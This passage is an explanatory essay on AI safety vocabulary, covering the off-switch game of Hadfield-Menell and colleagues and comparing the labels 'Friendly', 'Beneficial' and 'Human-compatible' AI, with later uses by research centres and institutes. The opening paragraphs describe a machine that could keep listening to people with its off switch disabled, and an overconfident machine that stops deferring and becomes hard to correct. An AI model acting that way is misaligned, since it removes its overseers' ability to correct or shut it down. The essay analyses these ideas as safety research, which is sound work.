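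A defender can reply that a machine that knows what people want doesn't need to defer to them, because it will do what they want anyway. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought this was too simple, since a human might know a fact that the machine has missed. That possibility gives the machine a reason to keep listening to people, but it could still listen with its off switch disabled.

A machine that is certain and wrong is more worrying. Suppose it assumes that people always do what they prefer, and it watches a man who is trying to give up smoking. Every cigarette he smokes makes it more confident that he wants to smoke. More evidence doesn't help, because the machine misinterprets it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left such faulty models to future work.

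People are probably too numerous and changeable for any machine ever to be completely certain about them. This is another possible reply, but the table shows that a machine can lose its reason to wait well before it is certain. At a probability of 0.99, waiting is only 0.2 better than acting, and an owner who is wrong one time in twenty more than cancels that advantage.

The researchers advised representing a machine's uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident machine will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. This is sensible, but the designers would have to get it right before the machine became too powerful to correct, a difficulty Yudkowsky had also faced in 2001. The game's case for deference is strongest while a machine is still learning and people can still judge its plans. The game also assumes that builders can give a machine the objective of satisfying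 human preferences.

### How the labels compare

| | Friendly AI | Beneficial AI | Human-compatible AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | Humans, who must also come to no harm | Society, or all of humanity | The people whose preferences the machine learns |
| Does it presuppose a superintelligence? | Not by definition, but that was the institute's main concern | No | No, though Russell wants his principles to work for one |
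| How humanlike does it sound? | Very; people imagine a companion | Hardly at all; a vaccine can be beneficial | Not very; it sounds like a hardware specification |
| Who could sign up to it? | Mostly people who took the institute's forecast seriously | Almost anyone | People who accept Russell's approach |

"Beneficial" gained the most supporters because it required them to accept the least. Yudkowsky and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, both signed the 2015 letter, although Yudkowsky now wants international monitoring of the kind of chips that Huang sells.

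A neutral label also doesn't stop people from describing machines as if they had personalities. Skeptic's *Stuart Russell — Human Compatible* (2020), an introduction to an interview about the book, calls Russell's machines "humble, altruistic". In the mathematics, "humble" means only that the machines are uncertain about their objective, and "altruistic" means only that the objective is someone else's.

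### The labels in 2025 and 2026

The Berkeley centre still has "human-compatible" in its name and describes the systems it wants as "provably beneficial". Some of the old vocabulary remains, as the Alignment Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible AI* gives the centre's objective as preventing "unfriendly AI".

Russell also helped found the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. Its name uses "safe" and "ethical", both of which were on Muehlhauser's 2014 list, rather than either of Russell's own labels.

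Goertzel, who is still trying to build an AGI, named a series of conferences "Beneficial AGI". The series began in Panama in 2024 and continued in 2025. He uses the term for a machine he hopes to see soon.

The Future of Life Institute, which did the most to spread the word "beneficial", has since made much stronger demands. Its 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has 134,015 signatories, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. In March 2026 the institute published a *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which opposes replacing people with machines in more and more roles. The term "pro-human" implies that some people are opposed, whereas almost anyone could support "beneficial" AI, including the companies that build it.
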